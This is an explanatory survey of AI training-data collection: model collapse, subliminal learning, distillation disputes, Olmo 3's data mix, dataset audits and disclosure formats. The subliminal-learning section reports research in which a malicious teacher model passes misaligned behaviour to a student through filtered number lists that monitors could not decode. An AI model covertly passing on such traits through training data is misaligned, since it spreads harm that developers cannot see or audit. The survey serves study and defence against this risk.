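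When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose with accumulation, although much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The children's stories would have been a poor test for such losses because their vocabulary is deliberately simple. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data in that experiment was synthetic.

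### The debate since 2024

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test than Gerstgrasser's, under which a model has collapsed if it is much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

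By that standard, accumulation can still do harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse for a broad class of models, even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that the models respond smoothly to changes in their parameters and each round has enough samples. They also constructed models without this smoothness that learn well from real data but collapse in the second round, even with all the original data still in the training set. These are mathematical counterexamples, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately.

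*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has the most pessimistic result: for a type of regression, if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping. In their setting, the synthetic share stays fixed and its labels come from a source that is systematically wrong, so more data brings more of the same error. Kang and colleagues say that their results with rewritten text contradict some such forecasts, but that their results with generated textbooks did resemble collapse.

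#### New real data in every round

Most of this work assumes that the supply of real data is fixed. In practice, people keep writing, but developers can't reliably separate human-written pages from machine-written ones. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for the bell curve. Each round adds a batch of real and generated values, and the model trains on all the batches so far without labels showing which values are real.

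If no batch contains new real values, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never falls below its starting level or rises to more than double it. If every batch contains some fixed share of real values, however small, the estimates eventually approach the true mean, though this can take a very long time. The error falls at the normal rate as long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, and more slowly when more than half is.

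| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10^15 times |

An estimated 24% of pages in web crawls were AI-written or AI-edited in August 2026. If that share keeps growing at its recent rate, it will pass half around the end of 2029. The theory does not apply exactly to these pages, since many are only partly machine-written and they come from many models. But it suggests that detecting machine-written text will become much more valuable as its share grows. Turgeman and Tirer also trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and found that image quality improved with any share of real data, but stopped improving after some rounds when the synthetic share was large.

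Experiments with text also show that fresh data stabilises a model, but only at a reduced level of variety. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. The variety of its writing fell almost to zero when it learned only from its own output, but a modest inflow of real text kept it stable. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) measured the loss of rare words in a tiny model trained on Charles Darwin's writing and then on its own output. After six generations, the model kept 4% of its original coverage of rare words. When 30% of each generation's data was fresh, it kept 41%, and the loss had levelled off by then.

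A language model is therefore unlikely to degenerate into nonsense as long as developers keep their old crawls and continue to add human writing. A more realistic danger is a gradual loss of rare words, dialects and unusual facts, which average scores may not reveal. Schaeffer and colleagues also take this risk seriously, although they consider the catastrophic predictions overstated.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

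In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, an effect that leaves no obvious sign in the text, unlike model collapse, which leaves signs such as repetition and a narrower vocabulary. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed answers containing anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

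Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become malicious through earlier training, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave malicious answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, although nothing in its training data was malicious.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, called the base model, and mostly disappeared when they did not. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, in which the teacher's preference for owls corresponds to small changes in its parameters that also slightly alter which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting parameters can best imitate those numbers through similar changes to its own parameters, which also give it the preference for owls. The same changes would have a different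 effect in a different base model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes the model towards some behaviour when researchers add it. According to this account, an instruction to love an animal adds such a direction to the teacher's activity, and the student learns it from the numbers. This would explain why preferences for some animals don't transfer. Researchers could not use steering vectors to make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

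*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might carry less risk. But the effect was also reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that models can also pass on skills through unrelated training data. Researchers trained a teacher model to count the letters in words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on the answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers did not improve. When the researchers trained only one type of component in both teacher and student, the gain was 32.5 points. A student with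 a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

Whether a trait can cross between unrelated models is less clear. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one full run, but smaller runs showed the same gap. The paper also cites a study in which influence passed between model families through ordinary prose, which can carry a trait in more ways than numbers can.

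Developers therefore cannot establish what a model will learn from a dataset just by reading it. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden trait in the number lists, but the models could not do so reliably. Statistical analysis can sometimes show that a dataset is unusual without identifying the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), 102 small teacher models that preferred dogs wrote number lists, and the teachers with the shortest lists tended to influence their students most. A developer might notice that the lists were short but would have no reason to connect this to a preference for dogs.

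Filtering out malicious sentences is useful, but a developer also needs to know which model wrote the data, what instructions it was given, and whether it shares a base model with the model being trained.

### What a record of generated data needs

A record of the model and the conditions under which it generated a text serves the same purpose as the web address of a scraped page or the place and date of a directly collected photograph.

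| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Generator's name and exact version | Companies update or withdraw models, so the same name may later refer to a different model or none |
| Its base model | Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share one |
| All prompts, including hidden system instructions | A single instruction to love owls was enough to affect 10,000 number lists |
| Source texts and sampling settings | Low temperature removes rare material, and a rewritten page may carry over the original's copyright |
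| The generator's own training data | The generator may repeat errors or test questions from it |
| Terms of use on the date of generation | They may restrict what others can do with the output |

Datasets often lack several of these entries, and sometimes the dataset's makers can't supply them. The developers of leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so the record can name the generator but not the data it was trained on. If that data includes text written by another model, as is now likely, the record is also missing that model's history. Text scraped from the web may not even be labelled with the generator's name. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that AI developers share information about what their models have written, but said it was unclear how anyone could track it at scale. The EU now asks developers about generator models under its disclosure rules.

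Developers' terms on training with their models' output vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use output to develop competing models. Meta's early Llama licences had a similar rule, which Meta relaxed in 2024. DeepSeek explicitly allows others to train on the output of its R1 model. These are contract terms, so they bind the customer who accepted them. It is less clear whether they bind someone who downloads the text from a public dataset, where it may not be labelled as model output.

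### The dispute over distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model is contentious, and in 2026 it led to a dispute between the United States and China.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

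In September, three US security agencies made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say the companies:

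- spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers, some of which automatically hide who the user is;
- used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional blocks;
- bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams;
- tried to obtain the models' written reasoning as well as their answers.

The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and greatly reduced the time and money needed to develop leading models.

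China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears, Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, which Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson said that the claims had no legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The exchange came shortly before the two governments were due to meet, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation ahead of planned talks* (2026).

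Both sides accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. The Americans object mainly to false accounts, hidden identities and broken terms, so the commerce ministry doesn't answer them by defending distillation as normal practice. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss, because several American developers trained on books and articles without permission and defend this as fair use, yet object when others train on their models' answers. They can reply that their customers had agreed not to do so, but many websites' terms also forbid AI training.

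The amount of text does not show how much the Chinese models benefited from American ones. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of a pretraining set, which may contain 15 trillion. But a few billion tokens of worked solutions from a leading model could make a large difference in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model answers. Measuring that difference would require training the same model with and without those solutions, and only the companies have the data to do it.

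A model can also learn from a competitor's output by accident. In 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included synthetic data in the pretraining of the model behind R1, but that the web pages it had scraped contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Without a record of where each document came from, outsiders can't easily tell from the finished model whether the copying was accidental or deliberate.

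## Mixed datasets and audits of the five methods

Large training sets usually combine several collection methods, but outsiders can seldom see the proportions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that most open models come with little more than a total token count. *Olmo 3* is an exception, giving the size of every source at every stage of training and usually naming the model that wrote any synthetic text.

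### The training data of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model in six stages. The first three were pretraining, *midtraining* (a short stage on text chosen to improve particular skills), and training on long documents. The last three stages made up post-training. In fine-tuning, the model imitated example answers. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers, and a program or another model scored them.

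The table gives sizes in tokens for the first three stages and in prompts for the others. Pretraining text has no labels in the usual sense, so the last column shows the scores developers used to select it.

| Stage | Component | Size | Method for instances | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | Scraped | Classifiers scored topic and quality |
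| Pretraining | Academic PDFs | 805 billion | Scraped | A classifier assigned topics |
| Pretraining | Code from GitHub (Stack-Edu) | 409 billion | Derived from a scraped dataset | Classifiers scored educational value |
| Pretraining | Maths web pages (FineMath) | 152 billion | Derived from a scraped dataset | A classifier scored quality |
| Pretraining | arXiv papers, Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 53 billion | Derived from scraped datasets | None |
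| Midtraining | Selected web pages and PDFs | 32.4 billion | Scraped | Mostly a quality classifier |
| Midtraining | Code, half of it with a passage to fill in | 10.0 billion | Derived | A program cut the passage from the code |
| Midtraining | Maths, code and questions based on scraped text | 31.3 billion | Synthetic and scraped | Models |
| Midtraining | Other generated maths | 11.8 billion | Synthetic | Models |
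| Midtraining | Worked reasoning | 8.3 billion | Synthetic, often from existing problems | Models, with some checks by programs |
| Midtraining | Instructions and answers (Flan and Tülu 3) | 6.1 billion | Derived | The parent datasets |
| Long documents | Sample of the midtraining data | 33.0 billion | Mixed | As in midtraining |
| Long documents | Long PDFs | 8.9 billion | Scraped | None |
| Long documents | Long PDFs with added exercises | 8.0 billion | Scraped and synthetic | Mostly a model |
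| Fine-tuning | Prompts with reasoning and answers | 2.27 million | Derived and synthetic | Models |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with two answers each | 200,000 | Derived prompts, synthetic answers | A fixed rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts | 104,869 | Mostly derived | Reference answers, tests or a model acting as judge |

Synthetic data makes up a much larger share of the training data after pretraining. The developers did not deliberately add any to the pretraining mix, though some machine-written pages will have entered through the crawl. *Olmo 3* marks 57.5% of the midtraining tokens as synthetic, and other models wrote the reasoning and answers used in fine-tuning.

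Synthetic text makes up only about 1% of all the tokens in pretraining and midtraining, but its effect is disproportionately large. Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet it raised the model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of this gain could have come from the training schedule, because updates to the model get smaller towards the end. But with a midtraining mix that had no maths, code or reasoning data, the maths score was 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the final mix.

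People outside the team wrote few of the fine-tuning prompts. Three sources that consist largely of human writing, WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, supplied about 188,000 of the prompts, or 8%. Some of the maths and coding prompts also derive from problems people wrote. The only likely case of direct collection is a set of 290 prompts about Olmo's identity, which the developers presumably wrote themselves.

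### Components that fit two methods

About 31% of the midtraining tokens are both scraped and synthetic. To make one component, the developers took posts and comments from academic Reddit forums and had GPT-4o mini turn them into multiple-choice questions. The questions take their facts from the forums and their wording from the model, so an accurate record has to list both methods. A record that listed only "synthetic" would omit that Reddit users wrote the originals, and one that listed only "scraped" would omit the model's possible mistakes and OpenAI's terms on using its output.

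Those terms can determine which generator a team uses. The Olmo developers found that SwallowMath, a dataset of rewritten maths pages, improved scores in their tests, but its makers had used Llama models, whose licence added restrictions. The Olmo developers therefore applied the same prompt to pages from the same source with a Qwen model. Their version raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by 18.5 points in a short training run, compared with 16.0 for the original. A similar remake of a programming dataset produced a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

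Derivation and scraping overlap even more often. The arXiv papers used for Olmo 3 came through two earlier datasets, RedPajama and Proof-Pile-2, and the collection stops in April 2023. The main web component is also partly derived, because the developers reused text that the DataComp-LM team had extracted from Common Crawl.

The academic PDFs were scraped from the web, but a model called olmOCR converted them to text, so a strange sentence may be the model's mistake rather than the author's. The Allen Institute's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, obeying robots.txt and avoiding paywalls. The developers then used two other models to find personal data. A conference paper and a bank statement can both link a name to an employer, so the developers also considered whether each type of document was meant for the public. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

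WildChat is harder to classify. It contains conversations between chatbots and members of the public, who received free access in return for agreeing that researchers could publish what they typed. Most of them came to use the chatbot, so they fit poorly under a definition of crowdsourcing that requires people to contribute for the dataset's sake. They fit better in Hutiri and colleagues' sub-category for crowd contributors who receive something other than money.

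A single tag doesn't fully describe Flan. *Olmo 3* marks it as synthetic, but Flan's makers put existing datasets into templates, so "derived" would be at least as accurate. The distinction matters for contamination. Olmo 3's developers searched the midtraining data and found many benchmark questions in Flan and in questions from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, including complete validation or test sets. They removed more than 60,000 items of DROP, a reading test, from the data. Removing leaked questions lowered some scores but raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One explanation is that the leaked copies had a different format from the test.

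#### Labels from a fixed rule

In each preference pair, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two answers before marking one as better, so the label records which model wrote the answer, and some rejected answers may well be correct.

This crude rule was still useful. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers think the model had little left to learn from imitating the larger Qwen model, but could still learn from the difference between the larger model's answers and much worse ones. People did not judge the answers, so a user who took the labels as human judgments would misunderstand what they measure.

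### How the developers chose the proportions

The amount of each source in the pretraining mix does not reflect how much was available. To set the proportions, the developers used small experimental models:

1. They trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, varying the proportions of sources and topics.
2. For each test task, they fitted a formula that predicted performance from the proportions.
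3. They searched for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

The resulting mix repeats the FineMath pages about 4.5 times on average and the GitHub code three times, but has only 55% as many Common Crawl tokens as the pool. It also favours science and software over other web topics. The proportions depend on the choice of tests, and the recommended mix changed accordingly when the team gave more weight to maths, code or general questions.

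For midtraining, the developers tested candidate sources separately. They trained one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, and another on 10 billion from the web alone. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. A source that improves one skill often weakens another, which helps explain why the mix has so many components.

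### Why published counts are hard to compare

Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted Olmo 3's pretraining mix with the tokenizer of another model, SmolLM2, and got 6.35 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. The count for academic PDFs hardly changed, but the count for code rose from 409 billion to 521 billion, raising its share of the mix from 6.9% to 8.2%. The recount also included some repeated passages that the Olmo developers had removed, but these made up only 1.63% of the web text.

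A list of sources may also describe the data available for training rather than the data a model was trained on. For Soofi S, a German and English model, Droste and colleagues report both. The pool for its first phase contained about 23 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on 20 trillion. In the second phase, it trained on slightly more tokens than the pool held, so it processed some text twice. Droste and colleagues also list sources they rejected, but give only aggregate statistics for commercially licensed material.

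Broad categories can hide the collection method. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a large model from Nvidia, groups filtered web pages with synthetic text based on web pages. This category accounts for about 49% of tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. Readers can't tell from these percentages alone whether people or a model wrote most of the text.

### Voice datasets: method, size and documentation

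The TEDI audit by Hutiri and colleagues compares collection methods across 114 datasets that contain human voices. The researchers searched the website Papers with Code, kept mostly datasets whose papers had more than ten citations, and added others that they knew were widely used or that these papers mentioned.

| Method | Primary data | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped | 30% | – |
| Derived | 25% | 36% |
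| Direct collection | 23% | 18% |
| Crowdsourced | 11% | 23% |
| Sampling | 8% | 13% |
| Proprietary | 7% | – |
| Synthetic | 2% | 28% |
| Not stated | – | 12% |

The first column adds up to 106% and the second to 130%, because a dataset can use several methods for the same layer. Makers evidently combine methods more often for labels than for recordings. For about one dataset in eight, the papers do not explain where the labels came from.

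Collection method is closely related to dataset size. Most datasets of up to 10 hours are collected directly. Between 10 and 1,000 hours the methods vary widely, and above 1,000 hours most datasets are scraped. Some sizes are estimates, because Hutiri and colleagues assumed ten seconds per clip when a paper gave only the number of clips.

Large datasets can also be built without scraping. Golos, a Russian speech dataset of about 1,240 hours, got 90% of its recordings from a crowdsourcing platform and the rest from direct collection. Ego4D, with 3,670 hours of first-person video, also combined the two methods. Common Voice has more than 30,000 hours from volunteers. The three derived datasets above 10,000 hours all come from LibriVox, whose readers are volunteers too. Volunteers are therefore the main source of very large speech datasets that aren't scraped, though these recordings are mostly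 of people reading aloud.

#### Which papers mention consent, privacy and pay

Papers on directly collected and crowdsourced datasets were more likely than others to discuss ethics. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets had documentation on whether contributors were compensated. More than half of the directly collected datasets and slightly under half of the crowdsourced ones had information about which groups the data represents. Documentation of scraped and derived datasets mostly omitted consent and privacy. Across all methods, very few papers described how to remove a record, track versions or withdraw the dataset.

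Even these results are generous, because a dataset counted as addressing consent if its documentation answered any one of TEDI's nine questions about it, such as whether consent was voluntary or whether people could withdraw it later. A licence counted too, even if the makers had no right to grant it.

The audit measures what dataset makers reported, not how they treated people. A laboratory may have a signed consent form from every speaker but not mention it in a short paper. Another team may write that participation was voluntary although its students felt obliged to take part. If a paper does not mention consent, that is stronger evidence that nobody asked for it when the dataset was scraped, because a team that had contacted thousands of YouTube users for permission would almost certainly have said so. For small studio recordings, an auditor would need to ask the makers whether they obtained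 consent.

### Sources and restrictions in 3,916 datasets

A much larger audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covers 3,717 text datasets, 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets. It extends the 2023 licence audit of 1,858 text datasets. Annotators traced each dataset through papers, websites and code repositories to its original sources, then recorded the dataset's licence and the terms attached to those sources.

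The text part covers only post-training data. The 3,717 text datasets contain 2.1 trillion tokens in total, about a third as many as Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so the audit is little help in judging what data language models are pretrained on. The speech part covers only speech recognition datasets. The video part covers published, highly cited or frequently downloaded datasets.

#### The move to the web and synthetic data

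Speech researchers once relied mainly on telephone calls, audiobooks and recordings they made with participants. Internet video, especially from YouTube, has overtaken these sources since 2018. No other source of speech or video in the audit reaches 100,000 hours. Since 2013, YouTube, the general web and synthetic material have together displaced films and photo libraries as sources for video datasets.

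Among text sources, encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply more than 1 trillion tokens. Synthetic text grew fastest, from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% by 2024, when it was the fifth-largest source. Synthetic examples averaged 1,756 tokens, compared with 1,065 for others, and more often involved open-ended writing. Only 23% of synthetic datasets included translation, compared with 72% of the rest.

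The most common generator was "ChatGPT" with no version given (15.0% of synthetic datasets), followed by GPT-4 (14.4%). OpenAI has offered many models under the name ChatGPT, so readers can't tell from the first group's records which model wrote the data.

These totals measure volume, so a single release can change them. VidProM, a 2024 collection of nearly 7 million generated videos, greatly increased the synthetic share of video by itself. The totals show where most of the hours and tokens come from, but a typical dataset may look quite different.

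#### Licences and source terms

Dataset licences are much more permissive than the terms of the underlying sources.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial or academic licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of content under such a licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of content with restrictions from a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

For text, the source restrictions often come from the terms that OpenAI or another developer sets on using model output. By this standard, the multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini wrote for Olmo 3 would count as restricted. For speech and video, the restrictions usually come from websites and social media platforms.

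The 99.8% figure probably overstates how much text is itself restricted, because a restriction on one source seems to count against everything in a dataset. About half the tokens come from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, whose share-alike licence allows commercial use. The figure is better understood as evidence that nearly every large text dataset has at least one source whose terms need checking. Longpre and colleagues leave developers to decide which terms to follow.

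#### Where dataset makers are

The audited data has grown to cover more than 600 languages and more than 60 countries, but its distribution across them has barely changed since 2013. Organisations in North America and Europe created 93% of the text tokens and more than 60% of the speech and video hours, while those in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of each.

The audit measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country contributes equally and close to 1 if one contributes nearly everything. The coefficient has stayed above 0.7. New countries can join without lowering it much if the largest contributors also keep growing.

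Counting datasets by where their makers are based shows more about who decides what to collect than about who appears in the data. Many of FHIBE's images came from participants in Africa, for example, but this count would assign them to Sony AI's location.

#### Newer counts

More recent audits cover more models but address narrower questions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. The metadata identified a training dataset for only 7.1% of the models and a base model for 29.6%. Fewer than 8% of the models had received even one "like" from another user, so most are probably obscure, and popular models may be documented at different rates. Among 3,338 datasets, 34.7% had no README file and 96.5% had no separate licence file. A dataset without a licence file may still have a licence, because uploaders can select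 one from a menu.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cautions that the people who upload data and models choose these licence labels themselves. It also notes that a licence audit can cover only models that name their training data. The developers of those models might be more or less careful than others, and there is no way to tell which, because the other models don't name their data.

### Missing details in papers on "diverse" datasets

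Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets and found that makers often omit facts they must have known. Of 21 datasets recorded in the real world, 13 lacked information about who recorded them, where and when. (The appendix lists 20 recorded datasets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Papers on scraped datasets often left out the search terms.

Only 56.3% of the datasets came with details of quality control, and only 36.8% had information on annotation quality, such as how annotators were trained and paid or when the team rejected their work. No image dataset in the sample came with a statistic for agreement between annotators, though several text datasets did. For 74.8% of the datasets, the makers did not discuss the limitations of their collection method.

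One reason is that only 40 of the 135 papers had a dataset as their main contribution. The others also had to present a new model, task or algorithm, which left less space for describing the data. Another is that researchers who hire a company to find participants may not know how it found them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Segment Anything, whose documentation is mostly clear but doesn't include the instructions given to the photographers, so readers can't tell whether the dataset's variety was planned or came from its size.

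Almost half of the datasets (48.5%) were evaluated by how well a new model performed on them. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can score well by learning shortcuts, as happened with SNLI, even if the data is not diverse. They suggest training a model on one dataset and testing it on another, or repeating a scrape to see whether the dataset's properties stay the same. A second scrape may differ because the web has changed, but users could learn from the difference how quickly the data is going out of date.

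### The five methods compared

The table describes typical cases, but costs and error rates vary widely within each method. Each component of a mixed dataset such as Olmo 3's needs a separate assessment. The entries on consent describe what each method makes possible or likely, because the audits can't show how most teams behaved.

| | Web scraping | Crowdsourcing | Direct collection | Derivation | Synthetic generation |
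|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Very low per item, but filtering takes a lot of computing | Moderate, and high for specialists | Highest: about $74 per published image for FHIBE | Low, unless experts have to correct the parent | Low per item once a simulator or model exists |
| **Scale** | Trillions of tokens | Usually thousands of items, but volunteers can supply far more | Usually small, though some robot collections reach thousands of hours | Limited by the parents | Almost unlimited in quantity, but variety can run out |
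| **Control** | Only over what to keep | Through instructions and checks | High over equipment, place and participants | Over selection and new labels | Very high with simulators and templates, lower with language models |
| **Typical error** | Spam, mismatched captions and over-represented views | Shared shortcuts, careless work and chatbot answers | Too few places or people, and many near-identical frames | Inherited mistakes and overlap with test sets | Domain gap, false statements and repetitive wording |
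| **Consent** | Rarely requested | Contributors agree to a task, but may know little about later uses | Signed forms are practical, except for bystanders | Depends on the parents, and withdrawals may not reach copies | Not needed for invented scenes, but source texts may contain personal data |
| **Traceability** | Good if the makers keep addresses and dates, until pages disappear | Worker IDs help, but a chatbot may have written the answer | Potentially the best, but papers often omit the details | Good only if every parent and version is named | Good if prompts and versions are recorded, but the generator's own training data is often unknown |

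## How data sources are recorded and disclosed

Outsiders usually learn where training data came from only if its makers tell them. Researchers disclose this voluntarily or because a conference requires it. The EU has required many AI developers to disclose it since August 2025, and California has since January 2026.

### Datasheets and Croissant files

A *datasheet* is a set of written answers to standard questions about a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how its makers collect, process, distribute and maintain it, and legal and ethical issues, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). The makers answer in prose, so they can explain oddities that no fixed form anticipates, but answers to the same question can range from a word to a page. Winata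 and colleagues object that datasheets have no scoring system, so reviewers can't use them to compare quality, and that dataset users seldom consult them.

*Croissant* is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists the dataset's name, licence and creators, every file with its checksum, and the type of data in each column. It can also mark the training and test sets. With this information, a program can load the data without custom code and detect whether a file has changed.

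Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, give an example for a small public sample of MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
"name": "MIMIC-IV Demo Dataset",
"version": "2.2",
"distribution": [
  { "name": "admissions.csv.gz", "sha256": "910b9f16..." }
],
"recordSet": [
  { "name": "admissions",
    "field": [
      { "name": "subject_id", "dataType": "cr:Int64" },
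      { "name": "admittime", "dataType": "sc:DateTime" }
    ] }
]
```

The long code after "sha256" is the file's fingerprint. The last lines describe a table of hospital admissions, with a whole number for each patient and a date and time for each admission. These types are correct, but MIMIC's makers shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect patients, so someone admitted in 2015 may have a recorded admission date in the 22nd century. A datasheet is the natural place to explain this.

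#### Uptake at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring Croissant files for its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025. Al Attrach and colleagues tried to retrieve a file for each of the 497 papers the track accepted that year and succeeded for 426 (86%). Nearly all of the other 71 papers had no public dataset to describe. Of the 425 papers that gave a dataset's address, 423 had a Croissant file, compared with 3 of the 72 that gave no address, many of which present a method or a test procedure.

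This near-complete uptake took little effort from most authors. Hugging Face, which hosts 321 of the datasets, and Kaggle both generate a Croissant file automatically after an upload. When Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven test datasets to both sites, Hugging Face's files did not describe the columns of five. In another case, Kaggle's file gave the type "date" to columns that count the minutes since a patient's admission. The researchers were promoting their own tool for writing Croissant files, so they had a reason to look for such faults.

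A Croissant file proves little about where the data came from, even if it has no errors. The fingerprint can show that a download matches the file the makers described, and software can check that the licence field contains a licence. Neither check shows that the labels are right, that anyone consented, or that the uploader had the right to grant the licence. Al Attrach and colleagues say that the format does not describe how the makers collected the data, and recommend a datasheet for that. An optional extension has room for intended uses, limitations and personal information, but the makers have to fill it in themselves.

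Other conferences require less. In 2025, Winata and colleagues found that ICML and ICLR, both major machine learning conferences, did not require datasheets or checklists for datasets, and they knew of no such rule at the main computer vision conferences. Interspeech, a speech conference, has had a checklist since 2024.

### The EU template

Datasheets and Croissant files mostly describe research datasets that anyone can download. Companies rarely publish the data behind their commercial models, but the EU's AI Act now requires them to publish at least a summary. The requirement applies to *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks, and covers open models as well as commercial ones. Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, but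 not documents that a finished chatbot looks up to answer a question.

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary with each new model. For models released before then, they have until 2 August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers may leave information out of an older model's summary if they can't find it, or could find it only with disproportionate effort, but they must explain why.

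The template's categories only partly match the five collection methods, because the template sorts data by how the developer obtained it, while the methods describe how the instances were created.

| Heading in the template | What the developer must disclose | Closest collection method |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | Derivation, though the contents may come from any method |
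| Private datasets licensed by rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video | None |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
| Scraped data | Crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the top domains | Web scraping |
| User data | Which of the developer's services it came from, and its type | None |
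| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or a description if they are not on the market | Synthetic generation, but only by AI models |
| Other sources | A description in prose | Crowdsourcing and direct collection |

#### Scraped pages under two headings

Common Crawl's snapshots count as public datasets because a third party compiled them and anyone can download them. The heading for scraped data covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf.

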